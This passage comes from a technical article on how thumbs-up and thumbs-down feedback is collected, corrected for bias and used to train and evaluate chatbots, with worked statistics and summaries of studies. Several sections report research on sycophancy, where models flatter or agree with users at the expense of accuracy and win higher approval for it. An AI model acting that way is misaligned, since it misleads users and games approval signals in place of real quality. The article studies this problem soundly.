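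There is less evidence on how voters differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, though the association was weak. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, about a third said they hadn't known they could. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and sought people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show how common voting is. Over half of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That rate is higher than the one in the logs, so respondents may have been unusually frequent voters, overestimated how often they voted, or both.

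Votes are also spread unevenly across kinds of prompts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined written feedback in two public collections of conversations. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample in both collections. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people test chatbots against each other, these prompts were also of lower quality, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, which comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality. The bias in a set of labels therefore depends on the product, and one developer's correction may not suit another's data.

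Anthropic's data show how hard it is to interpret a trend. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's chatbot Claude, includes monthly figures for its thumbs buttons. The positive share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Models improved in that time, so some of the rise probably reflects greater satisfaction. But a 65% increase in $a_+/a_-$ would also have raised the odds of a positive vote from 3.1 to 5.1, with no change in satisfaction. The researchers warn that voters select themselves and may favour very good or very bad interactions. They also found that software development's share of the votes fell, possibly because better models gave programmers less to complain about. They drew nearly equal samples from every full month, so their figures can't show whether thumbs up became more common per answer or thumbs down became rarer.

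### Treating silence as a negative label

A thumbs down is a deliberate objection, but a user who gives no feedback may have been content, busy, or unaware of the button. In the example, 7,920 of the 9,860 users who gave no feedback were satisfied, so treating silence as a bad label would add 132 false bad labels for every real thumbs down.

Some signals offer no alternative to silence. A user can leave a heart or copy an answer, but no button records the decision not to. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. If $s(x,y)$ is the chance that an answer satisfies the user and $a(x,y)$ the chance that a satisfied user reacts, then

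$$P(\text{reaction} \mid x,y) = s(x,y)\,a(x,y)$$

A label predictor trained with silence counted as 0 learns this product. The product is the right target for forecasting hearts, as Han and colleagues did. If $a$ is the same everywhere, the product also ranks answers correctly by satisfaction, and dividing it by $a$ recovers $s$. Many standard methods for such data rely on a constant $a$.

With chatbots, $a$ varies widely. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 90% are satisfied with a reply in casual conversation and 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are 30% and 4.5%, so the predictor would rank the less satisfying answer far higher.

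Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate both factors. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one small network to predict satisfaction and another to predict the chance of a reaction. For a silent user, the two predictions give the chance that the user was satisfied anyway:

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{s\,(1-a)}{1 - s\,a}$$

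When $s$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.01, the result is 0.798, so the developer learns almost nothing from a user's silence. When $a$ is 0.9, the result is 0.29, because most satisfied users would have reacted. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as fractional labels for the answers that got no reaction, retrains both networks and repeats the process.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with explicit ratings, which they converted to good or bad labels, hiding some to simulate silence. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained. Counting silence as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55% on the three datasets, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. ImplicitRM corrects for satisfied users who stay silent and for the varying chance of a reaction, and removing either correction made the results worse on all three datasets. Its advantage was greatest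 when reactions were rare. On one dataset, the gap in explained variation was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users reacted and 10 points when 90% did.

These results may overstate how well the method works, because even the lowest reaction rate in the simulation was far above the voting rates in most real logs. The data also contain only the product of $s$ and $a$, so swapping the two predictions would fit the observed reactions equally well. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated chances are correct. Logs alone cannot confirm this, so a developer would need some labels from users who would otherwise have stayed silent.

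A more cautious approach is to leave unclear cases out. The system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first has a model decide whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then scores it. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort all count as unclear. This avoids wrongly labelling results as bad, but the remaining data cover only users who made their views plain.

### Estimating a new model's label rate from old logs

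Now suppose a developer has logs from the old model and wants to forecast the fine-tuned model's thumbs-up rate before releasing it. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each logged answer more heavily if the new model is more likely to write it, and less heavily if it is less likely to. Let $L_i$ be 1 if logged answer $i$ received a thumbs up and 0 otherwise. For $n$ logged answers, the estimate is

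$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The propensity in the name is the old model's probability of writing the answer, which is separate from the user's chance of voting.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The old model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the new model writes each half the time. Users give a thumbs up to 1% of A answers and 3% of B answers, so the old model's thumbs-up rate is 1.4%. Each answer's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3% = 2%, which is the new model's true rate.

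The method requires the old model to have had some chance of writing every answer that the new model might write, a condition known as overlap. The developer must also know how likely each model is to write a given answer under the settings that produced the text. Prompts and users must stay the same, and users must react to an answer in the same way whichever model wrote it. The prompts may well change in a long conversation, since different early replies lead to different later prompts. Even when all these conditions hold, the method estimates how often the logged users would click, so their voting habits still affect the result.

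#### Why it fails on long answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is a product too. If the new model makes each token 1.05 times as likely as the old model did, a 200-token answer has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

Such weights make the estimate vary widely from one log to another. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If one answer in a log of 10,000 has a weight of 17,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 2.5. More often than not, the log will contain no such answer. Weights average 1 over everything the old model might write, so at most one answer in 17,000 can have a weight that large. The estimate then omits text that the new model is much more likely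 to write than the old one, and the omission can't be detected from the log.

When the old model is also the reference model, the weight is the exponential of the implied reward. In the KTO example, the good answer's implied reward of 8 gives a weight of nearly 3,000. Successful fine-tuning therefore makes the old logs less useful for evaluating the fine-tuned model.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on 4,961 prompts with logged answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried to estimate the average quality of four alternatives: an identical copy, a larger model, the same model with different instructions, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every answer, and they used those scores as the correct result. For the three altered systems, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. For the identical copy it should have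 been 100% but was 26%, apparently because the probabilities the software reported for finished text didn't match those used to write it. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the ordering was still right only 47% of the time. Smoothing stops a few answers from dominating, but it can't add answers missing from the log, and only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the altered systems typically wrote.

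Researchers who train models on older answers face the same problem. They usually weight individual tokens instead of multiplying the ratios together, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes. Another fix replaces the product with the average ratio per token, which would be 1.05 in the example. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias that depends on length. With a ratio of 1.05 per token, an answer of 20 tokens should have a weight of 2.7 and one of 200 tokens a weight of 17,000, but both get 1.05. That bias may be an acceptable trade for stability in training, but it makes a forecast of the thumbs-up rate wrong by an unknown amount.

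#### Where weighting can work

Weighting is more practical when the system makes a few discrete choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied a health coach that could use one of three tools or none, and answer briefly or in detail. With only eight combinations, the logs covered them well enough that at most 0.29% of the weights reached the researchers' cap of 50.

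Their seven users rated 80% of the turns, and the researchers corrected for the missing ratings by also dividing by each turn's estimated chance of being rated. This works only if that chance depends on recorded facts, such as the length of the conversation, and not on the unseen rating. In the thumbs example, the chance depends on the user's satisfaction. A developer with no other information would estimate that every user has a 1.4% chance of voting, and dividing all the votes by 1.4% leaves the positive share at 57%.

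In the pilot, using a tool on every turn had the best overall score, but it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. This is a reason to report results by group. It isn't a finding about such users, because the pilot had only seven people in four groups and at least one group had a single member.

### Repairing the gaps

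The easiest fix is to weight existing votes by user group. Suppose daily and occasional users each receive half the answers. Daily users are satisfied 90% of the time and vote on 4% of answers, while occasional users are satisfied 70% of the time and vote on 1%. Among the raw votes, 86% are positive. Averaging the two groups' positive shares equally gives the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

Weighting can correct for differences in how often each group votes, but it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to vote. If dissatisfied users in both groups are three times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, the groups' positive shares are 75% and 44%, and the weighted average is 59%. Weighting also can't represent a group that never votes.

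Asking a random sample of users for a label deals with mood more directly. The developer chooses conversations at random and asks whether the answer was good, so satisfaction doesn't affect who is asked, though it may still affect who replies. If half of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones reply, 77% of the replies are positive, close to the true 80%. Even if nothing is known about the users who didn't reply, the share who were satisfied must be between 40% and 88%, a much narrower range than the ordinary votes allow.

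A random sample also makes the ordinary votes more useful. Once the developer knows that satisfaction is about 80%, the 80 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down per 10,000 answers imply that users vote on about 1% of the answers that satisfy them and 3% of those that don't. Repeating the survey would show when those rates change. However, survey requests interrupt people, which may affect their responses. Users can also label only the answers they are shown, so the developer has to give some of them the fine-tuned model to collect labels for it.

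Paid raters can label the new model's answers before release. The model answers a random sample of real prompts, so the developer doesn't need probability weights, and the raters label all of the answers or a random subset. With 400 labels and 80% approval, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Random selection and full participation remove the voting problem, but the labels now reflect the raters' thresholds for approval instead of the users'. A rater may not know what the user needed or whether the advice worked. Comparing raters' labels with those of randomly surveyed users on the same answers would show how far the two differ.

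Raters can label fewer answers if a cheaper score covers the rest. Landesberg and Narayan used an inexpensive AI judge to score every new answer and a small labelled sample to convert its scores into predicted labels. If $\hat f_i$ is the prediction for answer $i$, $Y_j$ is the label on answer $j$, and $m$ of the $n$ answers have labels, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \big(Y_j - \hat f_j\big)$$

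The second term is the average error on the labelled answers. If the predictions average 0.78 but are on average 0.05 too high on the labelled sample, the estimate is 0.73. For the correction to be unbiased, the prediction for each labelled answer has to come from a version of the predictor fitted without that answer, and the developer has to choose at random which answers to label. The developer can choose some kinds of answer more often if they know each answer's probability of being chosen and weight the errors accordingly.

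In the test on 4,961 prompts, this approach ordered up to 94% of pairs of systems correctly, on average across sample sizes. Most of the improvement over weighting the old logs came from generating new answers, since the judge's raw scores for them already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. The labelled sample mattered more for the size of the estimates than for the ordering. Margins of error based on the raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the corrected method contained it about 95% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the labels here too, so the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't show that paid raters would agree with users.

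The new answers also need their own labels. Predictions fitted to the old model's answers were right on average for three of the four alternatives, but for the unhelpful one they were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. To catch such failures, Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new model.

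## What quality a thumbs-up measured

Even if every user voted on every answer, a developer would still have to work out what the votes measured. A measurement is valid if it measures what the person using it takes it to measure. Consistent labels can still be invalid. For example, if users always gave a thumbs up to answers that flattered them, the labels would be consistent, but a developer who took them as a measure of accuracy would be wrong. The same labels would be a good measure of how users felt when they clicked, so validity also depends on what the labels are used for.

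Nam and colleagues call the thumbs buttons in Google's coding assistant a direct signal of the user's satisfaction with a given turn. This assumes that the click expresses satisfaction and concerns that turn. A developer who trains a model on such clicks also assumes that a satisfying answer is a good one.

Users have their own ideas of what the thumbs buttons are for. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants received scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong and looked for a way to report the problem. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For potentially harmful answers and technical faults, some looked elsewhere first, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Counts of thumbs down may therefore miss some of the worst answers. A five-star scale didn't solve the problem, because participants were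 unsure what the stars covered.

### What one click can record

A thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, that the user liked its tone, that it agreed with them, that they were relieved to finish a task, or that an earlier message had helped. An evaluator can tell these apart by changing a single feature of an exchange and asking whether the user would still have clicked.

Suppose a programmer asks why a function crashes when a list is empty. The chatbot explains that the code divides by the length of the list, which is zero, and gives a corrected line. The programmer runs it, sees that the crash is gone, and gives the answer a thumbs up. If the correction had failed, the programmer probably wouldn't have done so, however friendly the explanation. This label is good evidence of correctness because the programmer tested the answer before voting.

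Another user skipped a sister's engagement party for a work dinner and asks whether the sister is overreacting. The chatbot replies warmly that putting work first was understandable, and gets a thumbs-up. The user could be rating the warmth or the agreement. To tell which, we would need the user's rating of an equally warm reply that took the sister's side, but the chatbot wrote only one reply. The thumbs-up is also weak evidence that the reply was correct, because the conversation doesn't include the sister's account.

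A third user needs a spreadsheet formula to add up last month's sales. The chatbot's first two formulas produce errors, and the third gives a total. The user says thanks, the chatbot replies that it was glad to help, and the user gives that last message, which contains no formula, a thumbs up. The user may be rewarding the formula that worked, or may just be glad to be done. Nobody has checked the total, which might include cancelled orders. KTO would still push the model towards the polite closing message, because that message has the label.

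Agreement and correctness are especially hard to separate in ordinary data, because users are often right. Suppose users are right on 90% of prompts, and the chatbot agrees with them half the time, whether or not they are right. Suppose also that correctness adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a thumbs-up and agreement adds 1.5, with a threshold of 1.

| User's view | Answer | Is the answer correct? | Chance of a thumbs up |
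|---|---|---|---|
| Right | agrees | yes | 73% |
| Right | disagrees | no | 27% |
| Wrong | agrees | no | 62% |
| Wrong | disagrees | yes | 38% |

Overall, 70% of the thumbs up go to correct answers, compared with 30% of the thumbs down. But when the user is wrong, 62% of the thumbs up go to incorrect answers. A developer who fact-checked a random sample would conclude that the labels were a fair guide to accuracy, and would find the reversal only by checking the prompts with mistaken users separately. Collecting more labels would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages.

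### The moment of the click

A user who votes on first reading knows whether an answer was friendly, clear and agreeable, but often doesn't yet know whether it was right. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways for chatbots to indicate how factual their answers are, uses a questionnaire to record participants' impressions of a chatbot after they read its answer and again after they learn whether the answer was correct. The change between the two ratings shows how much the first impression depended on what participants believed about accuracy.

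A developer could apply the same idea to thumbs ratings by asking one random group of users for a label immediately and another group a week later. If the later group approved of tax advice much less often but of recipes about as often, the immediate labels would be a poor measure of the quality of the tax advice. Late labels also have problems, because fewer people reply and other events affect their verdict. For example, an applicant who didn't get the job may blame a good cover letter.

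A label at the end of a conversation also raises the credit-assignment problem that worried Han and colleagues. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts people's messages to ChatGPT into types, treats short thank-yous as sign-offs that often follow a successful exchange. A closing thumbs up may work the same way. *Who's in Charge?* included all the turns before each rated message when it analysed votes on Claude's messages. This preserves the context of the vote but can't show which turn prompted it. A developer who needs to know could ask a sample of voters to point to the message that helped.

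### Approval of agreement

Experiments can test whether approval and quality diverge by measuring both. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on agreement with users, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. It studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

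In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains that the researchers made the two models for the live chat by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

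Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the response, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the response | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
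| Imagined dispute, with "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality but were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The reply's style didn't significantly affect either judgement about the dispute, so the effect on people's judgement doesn't depend on friendly phrasing.

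Approval can also depend on who people think wrote the answer. In the experiment with the two kinds of adviser, all the replies came from an AI system, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher, an effect about as large as that of sycophancy in the first experiment.

The study compared the sycophantic model only with one that disapproved of the user, so the results can't show how people would rate a balanced reply. In the live chat, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so less willingness to apologise was not necessarily a worse outcome for every participant. The researchers measured intentions more than behaviour, though they did analyse letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of these letters, 50% in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared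 with 75% in the other condition.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an objective persona told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two personas told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, so the instructions hardly affected what the model could answer. The personas differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The objective persona ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic persona 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

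In the first of two user studies, 200 people each talked with one persona about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective persona averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the baseline 4.41. After statistical adjustment, it was 0.64 points below the baseline and about half a point below each sycophantic persona. People also found the objective persona less respectful than all the others and trusted it less than the baseline. They did not rate the sycophantic personas detectably higher than the baseline, which already tended to agree with users. On one benchmark, the baseline shared the user's stated view 72% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about 50% of the time.

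In the second study, a separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback on their drafts from one persona and revised them. GPT-5.6-Sol, an AI grader, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had given the feedback. Revision raised scores by 0.30 points on average, and the final scores did not differ detectably between personas. The margins of error rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 points over the baseline for any persona. People who worked with the objective persona added more text, about 15 words on average compared with 9 for the baseline.

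A developer who chose between these personas by satisfaction would pick the baseline and lose 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure. But the study doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain point out that satisfaction, writing quality and accuracy were measured on different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answer, and the writers may have found the emails too easy for better feedback to matter. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

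### Approval of effort

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured approval and results on the same task. In their study at Microsoft Research, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 of them used a scaffold, which was two panels where they had to plan before the AI wrote a draft. One panel had questions about the message, the reader and the goal, and the other had ways to structure the brief and points to consider. The other 144 used the same assistant without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

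An AI judge scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 with the formatting removed, and those written with the scaffold averaged 0.09 points higher, a small but statistically reliable effect. Human raters scored a sample of 107 and found a larger advantage. The scaffold group also wrote better second briefs without it. When asked three days later what their first brief had been about, 65% of the scaffold group and 46% of the others remembered, although only 159 people replied.

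Yet people with the scaffold rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control, and reported a heavier mental load (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0). These ratings may be reasonable, since the scaffold group spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent 16, and a user might not think a slightly better brief is worth 12 more minutes. But participants couldn't properly weigh the extra time against the improvement, because each wrote the first brief either with or without the scaffold and never saw the alternative. Kewenig and colleagues note that the benefits of such a tool appear only after the task is done, and often only in comparison with other people's work. They cite a similar result from education, in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less.

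The studies so far used rating scales, but *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It studied gratitude writing, an exercise in which people write about what they are thankful for to feel better. Of the 401 participants, 199 had an AI assistant that asked reflective questions, each with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The rest had one that suggested text. Everyone answered questions about their wellbeing before and after writing.

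The 110 people who rated at least one question gave a thumbs up in about 86% of their ratings, on average. People with a higher share of thumbs up tended to find the experience of using the system better (correlation 0.33). The share had no statistically significant correlation with changes in the outcomes the exercise was meant to improve, which were life satisfaction, gratitude, the balance of good and bad feelings, and moral elevation (feeling moved or inspired by others' goodness). Those correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.15.

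That does not show there is no relationship. With 110 people, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.32. Most people also gave nearly all thumbs up, so their ratings varied little, which makes a relationship harder to detect. When Bui and colleagues compared the two assistants, approval and wellbeing partly moved together. People rated the one that suggested text as more usable, and it produced a larger rise in positive feelings, but they felt less ownership of the text they wrote with it.

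#### From ratings to thumbs

A change in average rating can't be converted directly into a change in the share of thumbs up. Suppose users give a thumbs up whenever they would rate an answer 4 or 5. If every rating dropped from 5 to 4, the average would fall by one point and the share of thumbs up would stay the same. If one user in five went from 4 to 3, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, but the share of thumbs up would fall by 20 percentage points. The half-point differences in these experiments therefore show whether approval rose or fell, but not how many thumbs would have changed.

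The ratings also came at the end of a task and mostly concerned the assistant as a whole, whereas a thumbs up applies to one message. They are better evidence than ordinary votes in one respect, because the researchers asked all participants for a rating. Differences in who chooses to vote therefore can't explain the results.

### The case for trusting users

For some requests, the user's reaction is a better measure of the quality that matters than an outsider's verdict. Someone who asks for a packed lunch that a fussy six-year-old will eat knows the child better than any expert rater does, and will know by the afternoon whether the suggestion worked. Similarly, someone who asks for an explanation that will make sense to a particular student knows the student better than a rater does, and can find out whether the explanation worked.

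The title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim. The researchers have a language model revise answers using either the user's feedback or only the conversation, and they test whether the feedback would be useful to anyone or merely reflects one person's taste. The feedback they study is written and can name the fault, while a thumbs down shows the developer only that the user knows of a problem.

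The outcome measures in the approval studies must be valid too. A grade for an email measures what the rubric covers, which may leave out what the writer cared about. When approval and outcome disagree, the outcome is therefore not always the better measure. Disagreement is most worrying when the user couldn't have known the outcome at the time of the click, as with a false answer that sounded right.

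Defenders of approval signals can also point to lasting use. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue. Han and colleagues also examined whether hearts correlated with users' return to Meta's chatbot. If people keep coming back to a product they approve of, their approval was probably more than a passing mood.

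The same faults can raise both approval and return visits, so return visits are not an independent check on quality. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, including the live chat, people's stated likelihood of using the sycophantic model again was 13% higher. A developer who compared approval with return visits would have found that they agreed, but would have learned nothing about the effect on people's relationships. An independent check measures something other than the user's opinion of the product, such as whether the code ran or a factual claim was true.

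### Labels tied to a stated criterion

The most direct remedy is to record which quality each label measures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, describe NVIDIA's version of this, called Binary Flexible Feedback. They observe that the good and bad labels in KTO rest on an unknown mixture of reasons. In their format, each label records whether an answer meets one named criterion, for example "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no".

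They found no existing data in this form, so they extracted it from written comments. Their source contains about 41,000 prompts with two answers each, and up to three annotators had written a paragraph about every answer. The extraction had several steps:

- A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the criteria in each comment. For each one it quoted the supporting words and recorded whether the answer met the criterion fully, partially or not at all.
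- The researchers removed criteria whose quotation did not match the comment, which was true of 2.2%.
- They removed "helpfulness", since it is an overall verdict, and the 13.8% of criteria that an answer met only partially.
- They kept a criterion only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something very similar about the same answer. A second model measured the similarity, so "correctness" could match "accuracy".

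The last step was by far the strictest, cutting about 1.2 million criteria to 100,000. Merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results against the original comments. Their majority verdict matched the extraction 89% of the time, though agreement among the volunteers was only moderate.

The reward model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It reads a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a criterion $c$, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

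$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c)$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is 2.2, which is the log-odds that the answer meets the criterion. As with the log-odds of a thumbs up, zero means the two outcomes are equally likely. But here the developer knows which quality the score refers to and can ask about accuracy and clarity separately.

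Wang and colleagues tested this model against one trained on comparisons of the same answers. They also trained a model to predict "Yes" or "No" for helpfulness alone, the nearest equivalent to an ordinary thumbs-up. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a reward model prefers the correct answer. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

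| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Many criteria, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Many criteria, asked about the one that suits the test | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The bottom row has an advantage over the others because the researchers chose a suitable criterion for each part of a benchmark. When they always asked about accuracy, the lead over the helpfulness model disappeared on JudgeBench, but most of it remained on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a model has to ignore style. Training on separate criteria therefore seems to help a model distinguish substance from presentation, but some of the improvement comes from telling it what to look for.

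The researchers also used the method to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. This raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the comparison-based reward model. The criteria may not explain the whole difference, because this experiment used a slower version of the reward model that reasons step by step before answering, and the comparison-based model did not.

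#### What stays ambiguous

A developer who scores answers on separate criteria still has to decide how much each one matters. If an answer is accurate but hard to read, the developer must decide whether it is good enough, which users did implicitly when they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The best balance also depends on the request, since a user with a medical question needs different things from one who wants a joke.

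A yes or no is also coarse for a long answer. Song notes that one overall judgement is inadequate for long texts because their errors and merits are spread unevenly. "Accuracy: no", for example, could describe an answer with one wrong date or one that is wrong throughout. Dropping the partial cases gives cleaner training data, but leaves the model without examples of the answers that are hardest to judge.

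Requiring all annotators to mention a criterion removes personal quirks, but it also removes a criterion that identifies a factual error if only one of three annotators notices the error. Wang and colleagues accept losing some correct criteria to get more reliable ones.

The method also can't recover reasons from existing thumbs, because a bare click comes with no comment. A developer would have to add a question to the product, and the answers would be only as good as the user's knowledge. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the earlier version of the paper reports that they described the other model this way about as often. Asking those users whether the advice was objective would have produced a clearly defined label with the same fault as the thumbs up. Users are better placed to say whether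 a formula ran or an explanation made sense to them, while accuracy and fairness need a judge who can check the facts or hear the other side.

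## Ranking and calibration in a model that predicts labels

A developer who trains a label predictor can check its scores against labels held out from training. Ranking ability is how well the predictor scores positively labelled answers above the others. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, users approve about 70% of the answers it scores 0.7. A predictor can have either property without the other. Choosing the best of several answers requires only ranking ability, while forecasting how many users will approve of a new model requires calibration.

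### Five measures

Suppose there are $n$ set-aside records. Let $p_i$ be the predicted chance that answer $i$ gets a thumbs up, and let $L_i$ be 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't.

Accuracy is the share of records on which the predictor favoured the outcome that occurred. The usual cut-off is 0.5:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,L_i = \mathbb{1}[p_i \ge 0.5]\,\big]$$

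Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. With $n_+$ good and $n_-$ bad answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,L_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,L_j=0}\Big(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big)$$

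Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Log loss is the predictor's training loss, averaged over the set-aside records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and label:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_i\log p_i + (1-L_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - L_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predictions with frequencies. The developer sorts the records into $K$ bins by predicted chance. If bin $k$ has $n_k$ records, an average prediction of $\bar p_k$ and a share $\bar L_k$ of thumbs up, then

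$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big\lvert \bar L_k - \bar p_k\big\rvert$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every prediction would not change it. ECE depends on their size. Log loss and the Brier score respond to both. If the true chance of approval is $q$, the expected Brier score of a prediction $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is random variation that no predictor can remove. The second is zero only when the prediction equals the true probability, which also minimizes the expected log loss.

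Several of these measures are misleading when positive labels are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers get a heart, and a predictor gives every answer a 0.1% chance of getting one. Its accuracy is 99.9%, because it always predicts no heart. It is also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair ties. Its log loss of 0.0079 and Brier score of 0.001 are low only because positive labels are rare. A developer judging another predictor on the same data should compare its losses with these two figures, not with zero.

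ECE can be 0 even when a predictor reverses the ranking. Suppose half of the answers have a 0.15% chance of a heart and half have a 0.05% chance, and the predictor swaps the two probabilities. With ten bins of equal width, all of the predictions fall into the lowest bin, where the average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.1%. The ECE is therefore 0, although the AUROC is 0.38. Bins with equal numbers of records would reveal the error, but they need a lot of data, because 100,000 answers contain only about 100 hearts, or an average of ten per bin.

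### A predictor that uses only the prompt

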